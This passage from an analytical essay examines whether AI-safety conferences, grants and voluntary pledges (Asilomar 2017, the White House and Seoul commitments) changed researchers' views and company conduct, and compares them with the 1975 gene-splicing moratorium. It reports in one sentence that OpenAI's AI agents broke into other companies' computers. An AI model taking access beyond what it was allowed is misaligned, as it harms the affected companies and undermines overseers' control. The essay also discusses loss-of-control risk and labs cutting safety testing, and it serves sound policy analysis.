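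FLI had encouraged small budgets, telling finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and had limited universities' overhead charges to 15%. Some applicants told Open Philanthropy they were thinking of withdrawing because the application was too much work for the money. Several strong first-round proposals from leading institutions did not appear in the second round. Open Philanthropy thought this might partly explain why the winning projects included rather little deep learning, which the most powerful systems would soon depend on.

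The grant winners' standing in the field was a better sign of respectability than the size of the grants. The winners included Thomas Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence; Manuela Veloso, one of its past presidents; and Francesca Rossi, president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Once the head of the field's main society had accepted money to work on safety, a professor could hardly warn a student that the topic was for cranks.

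### What came of the grants

The grantees reported on their progress at the workshop before the Asilomar conference. The programme published by Conn lists 25 speakers in the sessions for grant winners. By around that time, FLI had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops. The workshop count is generous because it includes workshops that grantees had only taken part in.

Open Philanthropy gave the grants a mixed review. It thought four projects were especially likely to help the field grow, and it found nine others promising and unlikely to have happened without the money. Eight more grants went to people or groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, who would quite likely have done similar work anyway. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried about researchers relabelling their existing work as safety research without changing it.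 Relabelling adds little to knowledge about controlling AI, but it is a sign that safety research had become respectable, because researchers would avoid a label that embarrassed them.

Open Philanthropy was partly judging its own grant. One of its two main reviewers, Daniel Dewey, had helped FLI run the competition, and FLI's staff read the review before publication. The review's doubts are therefore more convincing than its praise.

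Paul Christiano's grant had the most visible follow-up. He proposed to study AI systems that do what a human operator would have done, without asking the operator about every decision. Such a system could cause harm by predicting the operator wrongly, and the operator might not understand a complicated task well enough to supervise it. Christiano had joined OpenAI by the time of the workshop. Five months after it, he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Shane Legg, published a method for training AI systems from human judgments. People watched pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour and picked the better one. A second network learned to predict their choices, and the system then learned to behave in ways that this network rated highly. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these comparisons.

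Long Ouyang, another grantee, worked on programs that write other programs from a user's examples. Such programs tend to be too literal. If a user asks for a word beginning with "a", the program might just return "a". Ouyang wanted to make them infer what the user meant, as a human listener would. He also moved to OpenAI, where he was the lead author of a 2022 paper that used Christiano's kind of training to make language models follow instructions. OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT.

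FLI supported both men early, although its grants did not pay for their later work at OpenAI, and Christiano was already thinking about these problems when he went to San Juan. The research they went on to do was useful for safety, and it also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell, which helped start the commercial race that followed. Christiano has become more worried. In September 2026 he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

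One of the smallest grants, $49,310, went to AI Impacts, a project led by Katja Grace that studies when advanced AI might arrive. Grace (2015) explained in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this and another small grant were enough to employ a part-time researcher until September 2016. In 2016 the project began surveying AI researchers, and those surveys are now the main evidence on whether the field's opinion of safety research has changed.

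Some public money may also have followed. A programme director at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic research, contacted Stuart Russell partly because of the open letter. Russell then pressed for wording similar to FLI's in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy also wondered whether a military research programme on AI systems that explain their decisions was connected, but it had no specific evidence.

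### What researchers told the surveys

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey emailed in September and October 2019 to 3,030 researchers, most of whom had recently had papers accepted at one of the two leading machine learning conferences. Of these, 524 answered at least part of it. Asked "How much should AI safety be prioritized relative to today?", 68% said more or much more. AI Impacts has asked a similar question in several years, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) compares three rounds.

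| Survey | Respondents | Want safety research to have more priority |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 167 | 49% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 in the whole survey | 68% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 263 | 68% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,329 | 70% |

A change in definition may explain part of the large jump between 2016 and 2019, as Zhang and colleagues warned. In 2016, AI Impacts had asked about research "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks" rather than at making AI more capable. The 2019 definition also covered making systems more robust and trustworthy, which almost any engineer would support. But AI Impacts kept its original definition in 2022 and still got 68%, so the new wording cannot explain the whole rise. Chance can't easily explain it either, since the margin of error is only about eight percentage points for the 2016 figure and six for the 2022 one.

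Support for safety research grew over the same period even though researchers did not become more afraid of a catastrophe. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. The typical answer on whether AI doing its own research would greatly speed up progress did not change either. This is roughly what one would expect if the topic had become normal without the field adopting Bostrom's view of the danger, though researchers did become less hopeful about extremely good outcomes.

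Their support also had limits. In 2023, 54% of respondents said that Russell's worry, that a very capable AI system would do exactly what people asked instead of what they wanted, was very important or among the field's most important problems. But respondents generally did not think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, and 55% attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of the research.

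Critics have attacked these surveys, mostly over the extinction figures, as in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Because FLI once partly funded the survey project, one might also suspect that the results were biased toward what FLI hoped to find. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is reassuring, but people worried about AI may still have been more likely to answer.

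Two gaps matter more for judging the conferences. AI Impacts first asked its question in 2016, more than a year after Puerto Rico, so nobody knows how researchers would have answered in 2014. The surveys also recorded what researchers thought in private, not what they dared to say in front of colleagues, which is what a taboo restricts. The postdoc and the professor could both have ticked "much more" in 2014 and still hidden their views from each other. Detecting the end of a taboo would also require asking researchers what they believed their colleagues thought, and neither team reports having done so.

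Newer surveys show more alarm. The full title of *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' 2024 survey, sums up the result as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers, including people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

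### What else changed opinion

The grants programme clearly grew out of Puerto Rico, and the contact with the National Science Foundation partly did. The change in the surveys is harder to attribute to the conferences, because many other things influenced researchers in those years.

Bostrom's book came out before the Puerto Rico meeting and probably deserves some of the credit the meeting gets. But the book also provoked a lot of the scorn for safety research, and readers couldn't learn from it what their colleagues thought. The book and the meeting probably worked better together than either would have alone.

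In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, years before most experts had expected it. The match was very public, and people were still discussing it at Asilomar, where Alexander heard that one Go master would have "slapped" a student for playing one of AlphaGo's winning strategies. AlphaGo's win made surprising progress easier to believe. However, the 49% who wanted more safety research in AI Impacts' first survey had already heard about the match, which took place a couple of months earlier, so it probably doesn't account for much of the later rise.

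*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June 2016, probably did more than the meetings to make safety research respectable. Written by six researchers, mostly at Google and OpenAI, it described accidents that could happen with ordinary machine learning. For example, a cleaning robot might knock over a vase because its objective doesn't mention vases, or switch off its own camera because it is rewarded for seeing no mess. A student could build a small version of these problems and publish the results without mentioning superintelligence. The paper gave researchers specific problems to work on, which applause at a meeting could not do, and its timing fits the surveys well.

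"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was itself connected to the conferences, because three of its authors had taken part in FLI's grant programme. Amodei had reviewed applications, Christiano had a project grant, and Jacob Steinhardt had a grant for a summer school. They might have written the paper anyway, since all three already cared about the subject and two of them worked in the same small circle around OpenAI. Still, their involvement means that credit for making safety research respectable can't be neatly divided between the paper and the meetings.

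Deep learning may have mattered most. As companies put it into cars, phones and hospitals, researchers saw systems fail in ways nobody could explain, and safety became a practical problem for people with no interest in philosophy. The field also grew so fast that many of the researchers surveyed in 2023 had not been researchers in 2015 and may never have known there was a taboo. Without the conferences, the taboo would probably still have weakened by the early 2020s, though perhaps a few years later than it did, and with fewer trained people ready to work on safety when the labs began hiring them.

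AI systems have since given researchers more to worry about than any speaker at Asilomar could. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In an AI Impacts survey three years earlier, only 35% of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic, while 39% preferred faster progress. The two surveys asked different questions, so the comparison is rough, but wanting to stop development goes much further than the 2015 open letter, which called for more research.

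## When do voluntary pledges change what the signers do?

Voluntary pledges tend to change conduct when outsiders can detect a signer's violation and penalize it. Outsiders could do neither with the 23 principles of 2017. In 1975, at the same conference centre, molecular biologists had agreed on safety rules that a government agency soon enforced. Their case provides a standard for judging the AI signers.

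### One promise, four companies

Suppose four companies publish the same promise not to sell face-recognition software to the police. A games studio that has never made such software signs. A camera maker signs and cancels a police contract worth $5 million. A cloud company signs and later wants to bid for a police contract, but drops the plan when its engineers quote the promise and threaten to resign. A data broker signs the week legislators are debating a ban, and its lobbyists tell them the industry has already dealt with the problem.

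A promise constrains a signer if it makes them give up something they would otherwise have done. The camera maker and the cloud company gave something up and the studio did not, while the data broker's case is unclear.

One can test whether the pledge affected the studio by comparing its conduct before and after signing, and with that of similar studios that never signed. If nothing differs, the pledge didn't change the studio's conduct, though other studios may still have learned from it what their peers thought. For the camera maker, the best evidence is a dated plan that it dropped after signing. One also has to rule out ordinary business reasons, because companies often cancel contracts that lose money and can then credit the pledge to look better.

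Whether the promise influenced the cloud company depends on whether the engineers cited it and whether their leaving would have hurt the company. A promise can influence a signer this way even if the signer never meant it. The data broker's case is harder to judge, but its attitude to a law with the same wording is a good clue. A company that intends to keep its promise has little to lose from such a law, which would also bind its competitors. Opposing the law doesn't prove bad faith, since bills usually contain other provisions too.

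A signer can also be in two of these positions at once. The data broker might really stop selling to the police for a year, because the legislators wouldn't believe it otherwise. Something similar probably happened among the biologists.

### The biologists' pause

Recombinant DNA research, or gene splicing, means joining DNA from different organisms, usually so that bacteria will copy the result. In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 into the bacterium *E. coli*. SV40 can cause tumours in rodents, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. According to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a US bioethics commission, Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan on a summer course, where it alarmed her classmates and instructors. One instructor, Robert Pollack, phoned Berg to argue against it, and Berg dropped the experiment.

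Within two years, new methods had made gene splicing much easier. Researchers began asking for plasmids, small rings of DNA that carry new genes into bacteria, and some planned the kind of tumour virus experiment that Berg had given up, according to Time's *Doomsday*. In July 1974 a committee under Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that might make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs, or that would join DNA from animal tumour viruses to DNA that bacteria could copy.

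Biologists could tell from the letter whether it applied to the experiments they were planning. The requests for plasmids also show that some people would have gone ahead without it, and such evidence that a pledge constrained anyone is rare. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed", although many scientists protested against it. Cook-Deegan knows of no violation either. Someone may have violated it in secret, but biologists gain little from experiments they can't publish.

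But the sacrifice lasted only about seven months, until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where 150 invited participants from the United States and abroad discussed how to resume the work safely. They sorted experiments by risk and matched each class to one of four levels of containment. The precautions ranged from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to working behind airlocks, with showers and treated exhaust air. For riskier work, the participants also wanted researchers to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and they thought some experiments were too dangerous for any existing facility.

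According to Quartz, Berg observed that the scientists acknowledged the risks of other people's experiments but not their own. That is a good reason for laboratories to agree on the list together instead of each judging itself.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of American medical research, had set up an advisory committee on gene splicing. On the day the conference ended, the committee adopted the conference's draft statement as interim rules for federally funded work. In 1976, less than two years after scientists had asked their colleagues for voluntary restraint, NIH published full guidelines and made following them a condition of funding. The guidelines covered all gene splicing at any institution that took NIH money, even experiments that somebody else paid for, and most experiments first needed approval from a local safety committee.

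### What happened to people who broke the rules

In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a young German researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat gene for insulin, which Cook-Deegan calls the first mammalian gene cloned. He used a plasmid that NIH's advisers had approved but its director had not yet certified, apparently without knowing that he needed both approval and certification. A laboratory meeting on 4 February made clear that the plasmid was not allowed. Ullrich still went on to confirm on 2 March that the cloning had worked, and he destroyed the bacteria on 19 March, after his department head had talked to NIH. He then cloned the gene again with a certified plasmid, which worked less well and turned out to be less safe.

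Destroying the gene was a real loss in a field where laboratories were competing hard. But the heads of the laboratory did not mention the breach when they announced the achievement to reporters in May, and the public learned of it only in September, from the journal *Science*. The university and NIH investigated and took no further action. Some of the facts were still disputed in a patent case 20 years later.

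Outsiders also monitored compliance. The Environmental Defense Fund used a freedom of information request to discover that NIH had no signed agreement on file for the experiments of Charles Thomas, a Harvard researcher who openly said he thought the dangers of gene splicing were imaginary. NIH suspended his gene-splicing grants for five months, but investigators eventually concluded that he had followed the safety rules and that the problem was with the paperwork.

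Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), faced heavier consequences. In July 1980 he put recombinant genes into two patients with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. UCLA's ethics committee had been considering a similar plan for about a year, and later rejected it because the committee wanted more experiments on mice first. Cline did not mention recombinant genes in any of the plans he submitted. The Israeli committee had asked UCLA and NIH whether his research came under the gene-splicing rules.

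NIH withheld $162,283 that Cline was due for a project on mice and attached conditions to his other grants, and he resigned as head of a division. He appealed, arguing that the penalty was too harsh, but the Departmental Appeals Board rejected his appeal in *UCLA School of Medicine* (1982). The board acknowledged his complaints about UCLA's slow committee but did not accept them as an excuse.

Cline had also broken the rules on experimenting on people, which Cook-Deegan considers the more serious offence, so his punishment is weaker evidence that the biologists' pledge worked than it first appears. It is good evidence of the power of grant money, because NIH could stop paying without proving a crime or winning a lawsuit. NIH had no such power over companies that took no federal money, and the guidelines did not bind them.

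### Doubts about the 1975 story

At least some of the researchers at the 1975 conference were partly trying to keep politicians out, though scientists often describe the meeting as a noble choice to put safety ahead of careers. According to Quartz, one participant warned that doing nothing would lead to a public backlash and legislation. Two bills on gene splicing were before Congress by March 1977, and members introduced 14 more over the next few years. Observers thought a law was inevitable, but none passed. Blue and Hogan note that scientists, including Berg, have counted avoiding strict regulation among the conference's successes.

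The biologists were thus partly in the data broker's position. But they had paused their own work before any bill existed, and they later accepted rules from a government agency. The threat of legislation probably made their restraint firmer, because they would have struggled to persuade Congress if laboratories were visibly breaking the promise. A pledge made to avoid a law can still restrain its signers, but it may weaken once the threat has passed. NIH relaxed its guidelines rapidly in the early 1980s, though by then scientists also had good evidence that the early fears were exaggerated.

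Critics object more to what the conference left out. Alexander Capron, a lawyer who was one of four non-scientists taking part, brought many of its leaders back to Asilomar in 2000. In Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), he recalls a consensus that the original meeting had succeeded only because the organisers had limited it to questions of safety, setting aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings. The participants could hardly have agreed on those subjects in four days. Blue and Hogan object to this narrowing on the same democratic grounds as they object to FLI's closed meeting. They add that the people at the reunion thought the model no longer suitable, partly because commercial conflicts of interest now undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves.

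Commercial interests were also present in the 1970s. In *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Yi (2025) argues that the experiments that Mertz and another of Berg's students, John Morrow, planned, carried out or abandoned set off excitement as well as fear. He treats commercialisation as a central controversy of the period alongside public health. In November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique. The inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had both signed Berg's letter. The application did not break their pledge, because the letter was a call to postpone certain experiments and did not cover ownership of the method.

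### What the AI pledge lacked

FLI's choice of venue invited a comparison with the biologists, but the two pledges had little in common apart from the place.

| | Gene splicing, 1974 to 1976 | AI, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | A list of experiments to postpone, then a containment level for each class of experiment | 23 general principles, with no list of experiments or systems |
| Monitoring | Colleagues and journals at first; local safety committees and NIH from 1976 | None |
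| Sanction | Disapproval at first; loss of grants from 1976 | None, apart from possible embarrassment |
| Commercial stakes | A patent application and, from 1976, a few small companies | Large companies already competing for researchers and products |

The most important difference may be commercial. Biologists who waited seven months lost some time, but their rivals were waiting too, and they were competing mainly for discoveries and prizes. An AI company that holds back a product for that long can permanently lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. AI companies also pay for their own research, so no agency could have pressured them by withholding grants, as NIH could with biologists.

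Quartz concluded that the AI field needed to agree on which kinds of research were hazardous and how to limit them. This was harder for the people at Asilomar in 2017 than it had been for Berg's committee, which could point to a particular virus and a particular bacterium. Nobody in 2017 could name the experiment that would produce a dangerous AI system, and a list of guesses would never have won 90% support. But the organisers could have asked signers to do something checkable, such as publishing their safety tests.

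### Does reading a code of ethics help?

Principles might still work by making people think before they act. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested this with the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computing professionals. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half were told only that the company had strong ethical standards. The others were told that its culture was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then chose what to do in 11 situations, most based on real dilemmas that programmers had described online.

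Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to the choices of students or professionals in any of the 11 situations. In one that resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code were willing to write software that cheated on tests, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

These results suggest that good wording is not enough, but the experiment was fairly small and could have missed a modest effect. The comparison group had also heard about strong ethical standards, which may have narrowed the gap. More importantly, the participants had not promised anything, and the code McNamara and colleagues tested had no monitoring or sanction behind it. The lack of enforcement makes the experiment a reasonable guide to the 2017 principles, except that lab leaders signed those in public.

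Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards, and none of them had been willing to write the cheating software. The other students were significantly more willing. Perhaps remembering that a company had paid billions for the same decision influenced these nineteen in a way the code of ethics did not, although students who follow the news may also differ in other ways.

Codes have done better in other fields. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and two that found no significant effect. In one of the six, published in 1996, Donald McCabe, Linda Treviño and Kenneth Butterfield surveyed business people who had graduated from two colleges, one of which had an honour code. Those whose employers had a code of conduct reported less unethical behaviour at work, and the more strongly the company implemented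 its code, the less they reported. The effect of the college honour code also depended on how seriously the later employer took its own code.

An employer can train its staff in the rules, watch them and dismiss those who break them, so a company code works under conditions closer to those of NIH's guidelines than to those of the Asilomar Principles. The evidence on company codes has weaknesses, since people were reporting their own misconduct and decent companies may be more likely to write codes. Still, the evidence on putting codes into practice fits what happened with the biologists.

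### The White House commitments

AI companies have made more specific promises since 2017. Seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed eight commitments at the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to let outsiders attack their systems to find weaknesses, to protect their models from theft, and to publish what their systems could and could not do.

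Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company independently. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

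The scores for individual commitments are more useful than the overall average. All 16 companies reported what their systems could do, which they had strong commercial reasons to advertise. Only two shared information with the government in the way the commitments described, and none supported programmes to help citizens understand the technology. The average for labelling AI-made sound and images was 92%, but half of the companies did not make systems that produce either, so they got much of their credit without doing anything. The average for protecting models from theft was either 17% or 23%, depending on whether Palantir deserved no points or full marks, and the paper is inconsistent about which.

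A low score could mean that a company broke its word or that it kept its security arrangements secret, since Wang and colleagues counted only public evidence. A company that changed nothing could still score very well, because nobody scored the companies before July 2023 or scored similar companies that had not signed. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments better matched what the early signers were already doing. They recommend that companies report after six months on what they did about each commitment, partly to show whether they did anything they would not have done anyway.

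The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The commitments could be an honest stopgap or a way of making regulation look less urgent, and the only way to tell would be to see how the companies later responded to actual bills.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write frameworks for handling severe risks, and four more joined later. Each company was to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explain what it would do if a system reached them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the strongest promise, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company could not keep the risks below its thresholds. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

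Outsiders could at least check whether the signers of this pledge had published a framework for severe risks. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The other eight, which included Mistral and three Chinese companies, faced no penalty. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* adds that two of the eight, IBM and Samsung, had published documents that did not amount to such a framework.

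Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their frameworks before they signed, so signing required nothing new of them in that respect. The promise probably led some of the other nine companies to write theirs. xAI, for instance, produced a draft on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. But companies give up little by writing a document, and the documents did not always match what the companies had promised. METR found conditions for halting the release of a system in nine of the 12 documents, and conditions for halting development in eight.

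*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Low scores were to be expected, since nuclear power has had decades to develop its methods. But a company that had copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so lack of know-how explains only part of the shortfall.

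The frameworks' wording was a bigger obstacle to holding companies to them. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who would decide. Several companies also measured a system's risk by how much it added to the risk from competitors' systems. If one company releases a system that could help someone build a weapon, a second can argue that releasing a similar system adds little danger, and a third can point to both and argue the same. The total danger can then rise even though each company keeps to its framework.

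*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects that the labs define safety, test themselves against their own definition and interpret the results. It also acknowledges that several labs have delayed or restricted releases after internal tests. The labs' frameworks may have caused those delays, but outsiders can seldom tell whether they did or whether the product was just not ready.

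Companies can also rewrite their frameworks before a promise becomes inconvenient. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared 12 pairs of successive versions. Of 306 substantial changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The companies also added 173 new commitments, so those 230 changes made up slightly less than half of the combined total.

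When companies published an account of what they had changed, it did not disclose 64% of the changes by Zhu's strict standard. By a looser standard, which gives credit for mentioning the general kind of commitment, 30% were undisclosed. On the strict standard, 70% of weakened commitments went undisclosed, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. Zhu used AI models to help classify the changes and check the results, and no second person did so independently, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The direction of the findings stayed the same when other models repeated part of the work.

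Weakening a rule can be sensible, and NIH also weakened its rules. It published the proposed changes for comment and held a public meeting before adopting them, so critics could object in time. An AI company can change its rules without notice, and critics may have to discover the change themselves.

Since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The state has attached a penalty to what began as a voluntary promise, much as NIH did in 1976. But NIH wrote the rules that Cline broke, whereas each AI company writes its own framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that what would legally count as a violation remains unclear. Cline also lost $162,283, a year's funding for a research project, while a company that spends billions on AI could pay $1 million without changing its plans.

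## Did the signers avoid racing and cutting corners on safety?

The signers mostly did not avoid racing or cutting corners on safety. After Asilomar, signers who led AI companies founded rival laboratories, gave their testers less time and published less about how their systems worked. They also shared some safety research, and in August and September 2026 OpenAI announced two pauses in training its most capable models, at considerable cost. However, OpenAI announced the pauses after its AI agents had broken into other companies' computers, and it did not mention Asilomar when it explained the first one.

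Three of the Asilomar principles are relevant: AI researchers and developers should have a culture of cooperation, trust and transparency (Principle 4), teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety (Principle 5), and self-improving systems must have strict controls (Principle 22).

Six prominent signers now work for five competing companies. Altman runs OpenAI. Hassabis chairs Google DeepMind and is Alphabet's chief scientist, and Legg is Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist. Musk runs SpaceX, which took over xAI in February 2026. Sutskever leads Safe Superintelligence, which he co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI. Suleyman is at Microsoft, where he set up a team in November 2025 to build superintelligence.

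### Three more competitors

Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023, about two weeks before he signed FLI's open letter calling for a pause in training the largest systems. When he launched it in July, he said he had long been reluctant to build AGI, but that others would build it anyway and he would have little influence on the outcome as a spectator. Altman had given Musk much the same reason for founding OpenAI in 2015. Musk also said that a "maximally curious" AI would protect people because it would find them interesting, but interest doesn't guarantee protection, since biologists dissect animals they find interesting.

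Founding a competitor doesn't break Principle 5, which is titled "Race Avoidance" but covers only corner-cutting on safety standards. A new laboratory that tested its systems more carefully than the others would comply. xAI did not comply. It missed its own deadline of May 2025 for finishing its safety framework, and in July it released its Grok 4 model without a safety report. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote that he had hesitated to criticise a competitor, but that xAI's handling of safety was "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release reckless.

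xAI published both the framework and the report on 20 August, six weeks after the release. Embarrassment in front of other researchers may have helped, and that was the only penalty the Asilomar Principles ever had. But European rules for general-purpose AI models had taken effect on 2 August, and xAI had agreed to follow the safety chapter of the code that goes with them. The law is at least as good an explanation.

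Sutskever gave up more. He and his co-founders said that Safe Superintelligence would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so that no product deadline could rush them. This meant forgoing revenue, although investors gave the company $3 billion within a year. But they also planned to advance their system's abilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, which is still racing, though with less pressure from customers. The company has published almost nothing about its work, so outsiders can't tell whether safety is ahead, and it does poorly on the transparency part of Principle 4.

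Suleyman wrote in November 2025 that he rejected the idea of a race to AGI, and he said a month later that Microsoft would abandon any system that might run away from its makers. Until October 2025, a contract with OpenAI had barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own. Suleyman announced his team within weeks of the restriction ending, which is hard to reconcile with his rejection of a race.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

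OpenAI made the most direct promise to avoid a race in its Charter of April 2018, when Altman and Sutskever were both directors. It said it was worried about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI said it would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

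This promise was much more specific than Principle 5, since it named the company that had to act, what it had to do and roughly when. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether the conditions had been met. Suppose Google DeepMind had told OpenAI in 2024 that it had a 60% chance of building AGI by 2026. OpenAI could have answered that the real figure was 40%, that Google was too commercial to count as value-aligned, or that OpenAI was closer. Any of these answers would have released OpenAI from the promise, and no outsider could have overruled it.

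OpenAI also promised in the Charter to "actively cooperate" with other institutions. The same two words appear in Principle 5, which Altman and Sutskever had signed 15 months earlier, but the phrase is too common to be strong evidence of influence, and the Charter does not mention Asilomar.

OpenAI has never announced that it was invoking the Charter's promise. It came closest in November 2023, when the directors who had dismissed Altman discussed a merger with Anthropic that would have put Dario Amodei in charge. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had opposed the idea. The talks failed within days, and the directors did not publicly present them as a way to keep the promise.

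Earlier that year, in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman had still listed the promise among the arrangements meant to keep the company's incentives in line with a good outcome. In April 2026, OpenAI published new principles that omitted the promise (Euronews, 2026), although the Charter was still on the company's website in June. Earlier that April, Altman had written on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the remedy was to share the technology widely so that nobody held the ring.

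That reason for dropping the promise is coherent, because if everyone helped the leading project, one organisation would end up with the ring. But the timing reflects less well on OpenAI, which made the promise when it had few close competitors and dropped it when it had several, at least one of which, Anthropic, had a good claim to be safety-conscious. ANI's *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026) reports that Hassabis said in August that AGI was "close at hand". If he is right, somebody may already meet the two-year condition. The promise stood for eight years, and OpenAI seems to have given up nothing because of it.

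### Less time for testing

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent more than six months testing and adjusting it before release. But during that period it released ChatGPT, which used an older model. Helen Toner, an OpenAI director who had attended Asilomar, co-wrote a 2023 paper that praised Anthropic for delaying its own chatbot to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT had apparently set off. She was judging OpenAI by the standard in Principle 5, whether or not she had it in mind. Altman complained about the paper and, according to several accounts, tried to have her removed from the board.

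Google was rushing in January 2023, when the New York Times reported that the company planned a "green lane" to speed up its reviews of possible harms. That same month, Hassabis was urging other developers not to move fast and break things, but he did not yet run Google's main AI research.

OpenAI's own tests then got shorter. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that staff had about a week to test GPT-4o for the most serious dangers before a launch date managers had already set. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week with o3, a new reasoning model. OpenAI said automated tests had made the process more efficient.

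A shorter test isn't necessarily worse, because a program can run tests overnight that once took a team a month. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing, so testers with less than a week would have missed them.

OpenAI also broke a promise about research on controlling superintelligence. In July 2023 it said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to a new team under Sutskever and Jan Leike. Fortune later reported that the team never got that share. Both men left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

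Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report until about three weeks later, explaining that the early version had been experimental. In August 2025, sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul, and Google denied it. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it published no safety report, saying the model was not among its most capable.

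Both companies have also reserved the right to do less on safety if their rivals are less careful. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind wrote in its framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

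These clauses work against Principle 5 because they let one company's corner-cutting justify another's. They can be defended, since a company that keeps its expensive safeguards loses business without making anyone safer if customers simply move to a riskier product. OpenAI also attached conditions to its clause that an outsider could partly check, and it has not announced using it. Still, Principle 5 was meant to prevent companies from cutting corners in response to each other, and the companies planned for that separately instead of agreeing on a minimum standard.

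### What the laboratories shared

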